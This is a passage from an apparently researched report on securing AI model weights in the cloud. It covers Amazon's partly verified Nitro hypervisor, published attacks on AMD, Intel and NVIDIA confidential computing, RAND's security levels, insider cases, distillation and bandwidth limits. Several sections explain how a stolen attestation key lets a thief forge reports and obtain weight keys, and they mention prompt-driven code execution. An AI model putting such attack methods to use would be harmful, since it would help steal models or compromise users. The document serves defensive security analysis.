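| seL4 | A complete microkernel, about 9,000 lines | Functional correctness; in some configurations also security properties and correct machine code | Deployed, including in a US military research programme |
| SeKVM | Core of a Linux hypervisor, under 4,000 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of VMs | Research system |
| Arm CCA firmware | Early version of the monitor | Functional correctness and security of protected VMs | Research on firmware before its release |
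| Nitro Isolation Engine | The covered parts of a component in Rust | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity | On by default on Graviton5 servers |

Amazon's advance is mainly in deployment. Mulligan acknowledges that the ideas come from earlier research, but Amazon Science calls the result the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. "Partly verified" would be more accurate, because the proofs cover only part of the hypervisor. Customers benefit without switching anything on or changing their software.

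Experience with seL4 gives some reason to expect the proofs to hold in practice. AWS reports that its developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. Testing still has to cover the unverified parts and the assumptions that can't be expressed formally.

### Can outsiders check the proofs?

Amazon published a white paper on the engine in 2026, which Wilson's slides describe as open for public review. It covers the scope of the proofs and the assumptions behind them, so a model owner should read it before relying on the shorter announcements. The white paper is Amazon's own description, so a reviewer needs the engine's source code, the specifications and the proofs to confirm the result.

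As of December 2026, no outsider appears to have published a review of the code and proofs, which Amazon plans to open for inspection. Amazon has, however, released AutoCorrode, its library of tools and definitions for reasoning about μRust, so other researchers can examine the method. It also offered a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, where participants could work through proofs using examples from the engine.

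AWS says that the Isabelle proof assistant could check the logic of the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. The reviewer wouldn't have to follow each step.

Reading the specifications would take much longer, and the important part requires human judgment. A reviewer has to decide whether the observer sees as much as a real attacker would, whether the permitted disclosures are harmless, and whether the model of the processor leaves out anything that matters. The reviewer would also need to compile the source code and compare the result with what Amazon installs on its servers. Outsiders can already do much of this review for seL4, because its code and proofs are public.

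## Which attacks have defeated hardware isolation?

Amazon's proofs don't cover physical attacks, firmware or side channels, and researchers have broken isolation on other companies' hardware through all three. Most published attacks are on processors that researchers can buy, and they target AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines (VMs) or SGX, an older Intel technology.

### Attacks on the memory modules

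The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules, so a technician who taps the connection sees the data only as ciphertext. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the addresses sent with the data can still reveal which parts of memory a program uses. Attacks of this kind then seemed to require about $170,000 of equipment. Since 2024, researchers have published four attacks on memory that cost far less.

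The BadRAM attack, from a team at KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, uses about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. If the chip overstates the size, two addresses can point to the same memory, and an attacker can use the unguarded address to reach data behind the guarded one. *Rogue Memory*, the team's own account, explains that AMD had left the table of page owners unencrypted, so the researchers could rewrite it, fake attestation reports and put a back door into any VM protected by SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX resisted the attack because its firmware checks for duplicate addresses at startup.

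AMD added a similar check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says the attestation report now shows whether the server has passed it, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a server that hasn't.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, gets past the startup check. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory, which creates the duplicate addresses only after the check is over. WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, use interposers that read the memory traffic without changing it.

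| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Reply and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Faked attestation, back doors in VMs | AMD rated it medium severity and issued firmware |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; access to AMD's protected VMs | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix, Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer chips |
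| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD VM | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

### Why equal ciphertext is a weakness

With a given key, current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The older SGX for desktop computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that chip makers gave this up to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

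Suppose a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, and the encrypted "yes" always appears on the wires as 7c41 and "no" as e09b. An eavesdropper who learns what one of them means can read every later answer without breaking the encryption. Programs that sign messages can leak a secret key in a similar way, because the key's digits determine which stored values the program fetches.

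This method wouldn't work directly on a model's weights. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights have 256^16 (about 3 × 10^38) possible values, too many to list in a dictionary. It would be more practical to steal an attestation key and forge an attestation report, so that the key management service (KMS) releases the key that decrypts the weights.

### What can a thief do with an attestation key?

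Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false SGX or TDX reports on any computer, even one without hardware protection.

In the example of the trillion-parameter model, the KMS releases the data key only to a loader with the hash 9f3a. The thief writes 9f3a into a report, adds their own public key, and signs the report with the stolen attestation key. The report passes every KMS check, so the KMS encrypts the data key for the thief, who then needs only a copy of the encrypted weights. The thief could also use a forged report to make a user's phone send its prompts to a fake server.

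An attacker can steal the key from a server other than the one that runs the model. If the key management service (KMS) accepts any genuine Intel chip, the attacker can buy a server and extract its key without entering the cloud provider's data centre. WhatsApp's private AI service had a similar gap before Trail of Bits audited it.

A short list of approved chips greatly reduces this risk. Suppose a million chips can produce acceptable reports and thieves have the keys of one in 100,000. Any one of those ten stolen keys would open the model. If the policy allows only the 500 chips in the owner's cluster, and their keys are as likely to have been stolen as any others, the expected number of stolen keys that would work falls to 0.005.

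Chuang and colleagues recommend lists of approved machines, or proof that a chip is in a secure cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the second idea, and in *TEE Anchor* a known organisation vouches for the machine. Apple's ledger of every Google server in its fleet serves the same purpose. These defences assume that the operator of the approved machines is not the attacker.

A chip maker can also revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone notices the theft. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

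### The technician is out of scope

AMD and Intel don't dispute the interposer attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says that Battering RAM falls outside the published threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of TEE.fail. Intel says its memory encryption offers only "limited confidentiality protection" against someone with physical access, and it didn't assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack.

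Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, to protect against duplicate addresses. This should help against Battering RAM but would do much less against TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without changing it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a microcode update can't repair the memory encryption on current processors, so a real fix requires new hardware.

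The exclusion reasonably reflects what a chip can do, but it leaves the model owner exposed to the technician, one of the four insiders. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff as possible attackers, along with government surveillance. Cohere and other sellers of confidential computing promise protection from the infrastructure provider, whose employees include these technicians. TEE.fail concludes that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

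A technician acting alone would still have difficulty using TEE.fail, because the attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). In a well-run data centre, the person who can open the server and the person who can change its software should be different people. That separation doesn't protect against the provider itself, which employs both of them, or a thief who takes the whole server.

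### Attacks by a malicious hypervisor

Confidential VMs are supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so AMD and Intel treat successful attacks by one as flaws and usually fix them. The attacker needs control of the host's software but no equipment. The provider has that control, and so does anyone who takes over a conventional server.

On AMD's processors, several attacks target the table of page owners. In RMPocalypse, a 2025 attack summarised by Shen and Qin (2026) in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the hypervisor interferes with the table's initial contents during a gap in the setup. Fabricked, from 2026, misroutes the processor's internal traffic during startup. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to describe the same flaw, which it traces to a missing check in the firmware of some Zen 5 products. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related problem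 on the company's fourth- and fifth-generation server processors, where a hypervisor could make the chip's security processor copy old data from memory and lose the VM's latest changes.

A hypervisor can also attack a VM through the inputs it legitimately provides. Heckler and WeSee, both from 2024, inject false interrupts. BadAML, from 2025, hides code in the hardware description that the host gives the VM at startup. Attestation doesn't measure this description, so a VM can run the attacker's code and still pass.

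Other attacks only observe ciphertext. According to Wilke (2025), Intel's TDX stops the host's software from reading a VM's ciphertext, while AMD's SEV-SNP stopped it only from writing. Host software on AMD can therefore learn secrets by checking which ciphertexts match, without an interposer. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) goes further with a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker influences what the processor encrypts and compares the results. AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which blocks these software attacks, but TEE.fail still obtained ciphertext by reading it from the memory wires.

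Two attacks on Intel's TDX, TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025), let a host run a protected VM one instruction at a time and infer what it is doing, according to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026). *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in the TDX module. In the most serious, a VM could become open to debugging while moving to another server, which let the hypervisor take it over completely. The other four leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel supplied a corrected module between September 2025 and its first platform update of 2026.

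| Attack | Target | What the attacker gained | Reply or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler and WeSee, 2024 | SEV-SNP | Interference with a running VM | Finer isolation inside the VM |
| Heracles, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Secrets, by comparing ciphertexts | Ciphertext hiding on newer chips |
| BadAML, 2025 | Confidential VMs | Code running inside the VM | Finer isolation inside the VM |
| EntrySign, 2025 | AMD microcode, the processor's internal instructions | Control of the microcode | AMD update |
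| RMPocalypse, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Control of the initial page-owner table | AMD update |
| Fabricked, 2026 | SEV-SNP | A way around its hardware protection | AMD updates, apparently under the routing bulletin |
| Debugging during migration, 2026 | Intel TDX | Full control of a VM | Intel update |

AMD's longer list doesn't show that its design is worse. AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, which helped an outside researcher find several mistakes. Flaws in closed firmware are harder to find, for attackers as well as researchers.

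A fix protects a model owner only if the key policy requires it, because a malicious provider could leave the old firmware in place. Version numbers in the attestation are meant to reveal old firmware, but they aren't always enough. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from November and December 2025 for its main server processors, to fix a flaw that let attackers run their own code in AMD's security firmware. It also specifies which status bit customers should check.

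### Forging AMD's version numbers

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a server with old firmware can't pass for an updated one. Each chip has a secret root seed. To get the key for firmware version 22, the chip hashes the seed 233 times, once for each step down from version 255. Hashing the result once more gives the key for version 21, but the hash can't be reversed to get the key for version 23. An attacker who breaks version 22 can therefore get the keys only for that version and older ones.

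On EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the chip's security processor and extract the root seed. With that seed, they could sign a valid attestation report for any firmware version. Earlier researchers had extracted such seeds by disturbing the chip's voltage, which required opening the server. Shen and Qin's attack needs only software, but the attacker must replace the server's firmware and restart the server.

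AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. The mitigation protects servers that run newer firmware, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall the old version. Someone who owns a Milan server can do this at leisure and then use the server's key against customers elsewhere. Shen and Qin propose a hardware fix that blocks changes to the part of the chip that stores the seed. In the meantime, a model owner can refuse attestations from Milan processors or accept them only from a list of known chips.

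### Attacks from a neighbouring VM

An attacker's cheapest position is a rented VM on the same server as the victim. In 2025, Hertogh and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested an attack from this position on Google's and Amazon's production clouds. They combined L1 Terminal Fault, an Intel processor flaw known since 2018, with a common weakness in hypervisor code. On Google's cloud, they recovered the private key of a web server in another VM. On Amazon's, the same method leaked some of the hypervisor's data but no other customer's data.

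Separate cores alone wouldn't have prevented this attack, because it makes the hypervisor load the victim's data into the cache of the attacker's own core. Nitro withstood it because its hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, so it had no victim's data to load. The test supports Amazon's claim about that feature and is better evidence than a review based on interviews, but it covers only one family of attacks on older Intel processors.

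VMScape, published by ETH Zurich in the same year, instead attacks the program on a conventional host that imitates disks and network devices for a VM. On one AMD processor it leaked 32 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker would need almost 1,000 years to copy a terabyte of weights, but only one second to copy a 32-byte key once they had found it. Linux's developers have issued a patch. Nitro handles disks and network devices on separate cards, which should remove the target. The paper doesn't demonstrate the attack on Nitro.

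RowHammer attacks change data rather than read it. Very rapid access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another customer. A flipped bit might only make an answer wrong, but in an address table it could give an attacker access to someone else's memory. *A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques* (Kawasaki and Akiyama, 2025) explains that software defences are hard to evaluate because their strength and overhead depend on how each machine maps addresses to memory chips. It presents a simulator that can test defences with many different mappings.

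An ordinary bug in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can be as useful as a side channel to an attacker who shares the same physical machine. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory-corruption flaw in a hypervisor used in production. If AI systems make such flaws easier to find, small and formally verified components become more valuable.

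### Have researchers broken confidential accelerators?

TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing in practice without compromising a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. The main processor's report should have exposed the swap, but they had forged it with the stolen Intel key. A customer would have seen valid evidence for both chips while the work ran unprotected. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model.

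Tying the GPU's report to the main processor's would help only while the main processor's report could be trusted. This is a practical example of the dependence that the SL5 draft criticises in Blackwell. If the key service releases the weights based on the two reports, an attacker needs only to break an Intel processor to get a model meant for NVIDIA's protected memory.

Researchers know less about the GPU itself. Much of the design of NVIDIA's confidential mode is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece it together from scattered sources for their 2025 analysis. A malicious host could learn something about the workload from the leaks that Jang lists for the Hopper generation, but they don't amount to a demonstrated theft of weights.

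The interposers also don't fit an H100, because its memory is in the same package as the processor and has no slots. Tapping that memory would take more skill, but the H100 doesn't encrypt it, so an attacker who succeeded could read the weights directly. NVIDIA, like AMD and Intel, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

In the table below, "untested" means none of the studies described above tried the attack on that design, so it may or may not work.

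| Attack class | Nitro | Confidential VM | Confidential accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping or altering memory | Untested; Amazon relies on guards and procedures | Broken on AMD and Intel; current chips have no full fix | Untested on the GPU's own memory |
| Forged attestation | Untested | Achieved on AMD and Intel | Achieved with a genuine report from another computer's GPU |
| Malicious hypervisor | No protection by design, because customers have to trust Amazon's hypervisor | Broken repeatedly on AMD and at least once on Intel; updates for most flaws | Some information may leak; theft of weights untested |
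| Processor side channel from a neighbour | Tested in 2025; leaked hypervisor data, no customer data | Untested on a public cloud | Untested |
| Bit flips caused by a neighbour | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Approved operations in a harmful order | Untested on Trainium | Not applicable | Described in the SL5 draft; untested |

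## How much of the risk of model theft does this remove?

Most ways of stealing a model's weights don't involve a cloud provider's staff. RAND (2024) listed 38 ways, in nine categories. It included only those that someone had already used against real systems or that the 32 experts it interviewed considered realistic. The experts included eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

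RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their resources, and each of its security levels is meant to stop one class and all classes with fewer resources.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Keys in a key management system, tracking of copies |
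| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Confidential computing when available, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

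Insiders are outside the scope of SL2, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND introduces confidential computing only at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step in protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed about how much security the upper levels need, since some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

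### What happens to the 38 routes?

The table below shows how zero operator access (ZOA), as on Amazon's Nitro servers, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) with attested key release would affect RAND's nine categories of attack if both work as designed. The verdicts are judgments based on those designs and don't come from RAND. "Narrowed" means the route still works, but for fewer people or in fewer ways.

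| Category (number of routes) | ZOA | TEE | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Narrowed | Narrowed | An intruder on the host has few tools or finds encrypted memory, but a bug in approved software still exposes the weights |
| Stolen credentials (4) | Closed for cloud staff's server logins | Narrowed for the developer's staff too | A password alone no longer opens the memory or releases the key, but an administrator's password may change the key policy |
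| Flaws in the access controls (4) | Left | Left | Attestation adds keys and code that an attacker can target |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Left | Left | Wrong settings and forgotten copies are outside the protected server |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Left | Left | They use the public interface or software that the developer has approved |
| Access to data or networks (3) | Narrowed | Narrowed | Wiretaps mostly yield ciphertext, but side channels remain |
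| Physical access (7) | Mostly left | Narrowed | A stolen memory module is unreadable, but a device attached to a running server can defeat current chips |
| Supply chain (3) | Narrowed | Narrowed | The cloud provider is a supplier and loses much of its access, but an altered chip or library can still get in |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery (5) | Narrowed | Narrowed | A bribed cloud engineer has no command that copies memory, but a bribed researcher at the developer may have one |

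Zero operator access and hardware isolation don't completely eliminate any category of attack. They most clearly reduce the risk from someone with staff access at the provider, whether through a job, a bribe or a stolen password. RAND warns that stronger protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. For example, a developer could shut out every cloud employee and still lose its model through an unprotected backup.

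### Would these designs have stopped known insiders?

The best-documented insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, a specialised network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model weights.

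A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He said the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison because he considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

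Neither zero operator access nor a TEE would have stopped Ding. Both protect data on a server from people who have no reason to read it, whereas Google gave Ding access to confidential designs as part of his job. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of knowledge is harder to protect than weights. It is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper recommends dividing it up so that few people know the whole. Google could also have looked for large uploads to personal accounts. Its office entry records were little help, because while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his badge.

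The 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One was a different kind of case. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, wrote software that searched for Amazon cloud customers with misconfigured firewalls, according to Finextra's *Appeals court rules Capital One hacker's sentence was too light*. She obtained information about roughly 100 million Americans and six million Canadians. She also hacked more than two dozen other organisations and used some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*.

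In 2022 a judge sentenced Thompson to time served and five years' probation. The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated that sentence in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). The same judge again imposed no further prison time, but ordered five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, and kept the original order to repay $40.7 million, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

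Zero operator access wouldn't have prevented this breach either, because Thompson got in through mistakes in the customers' own settings, not through an Amazon employee's access. Attested key release might have helped. If a key service had released the decryption key only to approved software, someone with stolen cloud credentials could have copied the files but not read them. That would be hard to arrange for a bank's customer records, because many programs use them, but it is more practical for a model's weights, which only a few programs need to read.

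### Has a cloud employee ever stolen a model's weights?

No theft of model weights by a cloud insider appears to be publicly known. The known leaks happened after developers had given their weights to someone else. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Confidential computing on the developers' own servers wouldn't have prevented either leak, though the developers could have required recipients to run the models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

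The lack of a public case is weak evidence that cloud insiders are harmless. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights through a recruited cloud technician would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model privately.

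### The developer's own people and software

A developer's researchers need to run, test and modify its models, so some of them have legitimate access that no restriction on cloud staff affects. The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, or of losing control of their account to someone who does. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one theft is

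1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 20 people it is about 2%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it drastically cuts the number of people with access to them, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

Restricted interfaces ease the conflict. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants authorised staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. A researcher could then ask the model questions or run an approved experiment without being able to download the weights. Attested key release makes this much easier to enforce, because the key goes to the approved software rather than the researcher. This control over its own staff may be worth more to a developer than the protection from cloud staff.

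An outsider can also take over an employee's account through a machine the company doesn't control. RAND cites a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Attackers can also steal weights through the software that runs the model, because attestation doesn't stop malicious code that arrives inside an approved release, for example in a third-party library. RAND also lists attacks that use prompts to make the model's software run an attacker's code. At SL3, RAND tells developers to minimize outside code in programs that access the weights. At SL5, it tells them to write the software themselves or get it from an extremely reliable source.

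Developers also have to protect every other copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. RAND considers five settings in which a company may use a model: training, research, internal use, a public service, and a customer's own premises. Confidential inference covers only some of these.

### Copying a model through its answers

Zero operator access and TEEs do not stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, because those answers leave the server in the normal way and go to someone with a valid account. RAND counts such mimicry as part of the problem of protecting weights, and large-scale distillation is hard for private AI services to detect.

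Developers have reported this happening on a large scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' answers for training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check these accusations.

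By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on requests made with the same credentials. They also include monitoring for malicious queries, but it would have to detect that thousands of accounts were working together.

Distillation gives the competitor less than theft does. The copy usually performs worse than the original, and the competitor needs its own model and computing power to train it. A thief with the weights gets the original and can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND lists a separate attack, model extraction, in which the attacker tries to recover the weights themselves from the model's answers. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks like these was very uncertain. One SL5 countermeasure is to make every request take the same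 time, so that attackers can't learn anything about the model from response times.

### How quickly can a terabyte leave?

The size of the weights offers a defence that doesn't depend on identifying the thief. If the connection out of the data centre is slow enough, copying the whole model takes a long time. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

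| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A thief could finish copying the weights overnight at 1 Gbit/s, but at 10 Mbit/s the security team has more than a week to notice, even if the thief uses the entire connection. The bandwidth limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit in its software.

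The thief could store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which would halve the file and cut the transfer from 9.3 days to about 4.6, though the model would usually lose some quality. Someone who can enter the building could carry the weights out on a disk. A limit that protects a terabyte also doesn't protect small secrets. If Ding's 2,000 pages had been plain text with about 3,000 characters each, they would have crossed a 10 Mbit/s connection in five seconds.

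A limit on outgoing data is also hard to combine with a popular public service. If each user receives 100 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, a 10 Mbit/s connection could serve about 3,000 users at once. A million users would need 3.2 Gbit/s, and at that speed an attacker could copy out a terabyte in 42 minutes. The developer could give each server its own low limit, but an attacker who controlled many servers could take a different part of the model from each.

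This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Both views can be right for different services. A strict limit would hardly bother a few hundred researchers using a model inside a company, because they generate little text, but it could make a public chatbot unusable.

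The limit can protect the developer against its own employees and outside hackers, whom zero operator access doesn't stop. It offers much less protection against the cloud provider, because on a rented cloud the provider usually controls the network equipment that would enforce the limit.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains "weight enclaves", separate areas for systems that read the weights directly. They are unrelated to Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Each must be in a single building and run only tested and signed software. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they can experiment more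 freely elsewhere on the isolated network.

The main safeguard against copying is a physical limit on outbound traffic from each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and how long the owner wants a theft to take. They suggest reducing legitimate traffic by sending out the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. A powerful model could also send out a short plan for an experiment and leave the details to a weaker model outside the enclave.

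Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted disks. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since the sites constantly need to exchange updates. A full update for a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send at 10 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, exchanging updates on disks once a day.

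The draft's staff controls address the physical attacks that current chips can't withstand. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The escort rule also applies to suppliers, so a cloud provider's technician who isn't at the highest level would need a constant escort. To attach a device to a memory module, an attacker would then need an accomplice or an inattentive escort.

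All staff must fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company rechecks them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in more sensitive jobs must also report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people, at least one of them at the highest level, must approve operations on the weights.

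Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and one of their main open questions is whether private vetting is enough for SL5. A foreign intelligence service might recruit someone years before that person applies for a job, or threaten an employee's family after the employee has passed a background check. The rule that two people must act together is meant to limit the damage when vetting fails.

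These rules don't fit an ordinary rented cloud, where many customers share the same buildings and the provider's technicians move between their machines. A provider could build a dedicated site for one developer, and data centre companies take part in the SL5 Task Force. But the draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the network. It is mainly designed for a company whose AI does research internally, so it is of little use to a developer that sells access to its best model through Amazon Bedrock.

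### A data centre that only answers questions

In August 2026, RAND proposed a narrower design for running finished models at SL5. Its secure inference data centres divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. A diode on the path that brings prompts in can't carry weights out, even if an attacker takes over the software at both ends. Answers still have to leave, so the outward path needs close control. RAND wants formal proofs for the rules on communication between the parts.

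The design is more secure because its software is fixed, its connections are limited, and few people can enter the building. A public AI service that changes its software every week couldn't work this way. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. RAND now says that developers could build these specialised data centres with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the new design gives up most of the connections and flexibility that made the general problem hard. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so nobody has yet tested the claim in a working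 facility.

### What have developers committed to?

AI developers' public commitments describe their own security measures in more detail than what a cloud provider's staff can reach. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including two-person approval for access to weights and an early form of limits on outbound bandwidth. However, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers these controls had to withstand. That exclusion seems to cover a skilled cloud engineer working for a foreign government.

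In May 2024, OpenAI proposed that the industry develop AI chips with their own cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. OpenAI did not say that it already protected its own models this way. Google DeepMind's safety framework, published the same month, also described protection that Google's own chips didn't yet have.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, a goal a developer could meet without ever adopting the standard. Neither the contributions nor the goal guarantees that a cloud provider can't reach the weights a company runs on rented machines.

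### A rough estimate

Nobody has published reliable figures for the chance of a theft by each route, so the share of the risk that these designs remove can only be illustrated. Suppose that a developer faces the following chances of losing its weights in a given year, and that the routes are independent:

| Route | Before | With zero operator access | With attested key release as well |
|---|---|---|---|
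| Cloud insider | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Developer's staff and credentials | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Software pipeline | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Copies elsewhere | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| At least one theft | 7.8% | 6.9% | 5.5% |

In this example, zero operator access removes 90% of the risk from cloud insiders but only about 11% of the total risk. Adding attested key release increases the total reduction to about 29%, mostly because it also restricts the developer's staff. If the risk from cloud insiders were 5% instead of 1%, zero operator access alone would lower the total from 11.5% to 7.3%, a reduction of more than a third.

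The calculation overstates the reduction in risk when an attacker can choose between routes. Suppose a foreign intelligence service could get the weights by bribing a cloud engineer for $2 million or a researcher at the developer for $3 million. Closing the first route would raise the cost of the theft by only $1 million, which a service that badly wanted the model would pay.

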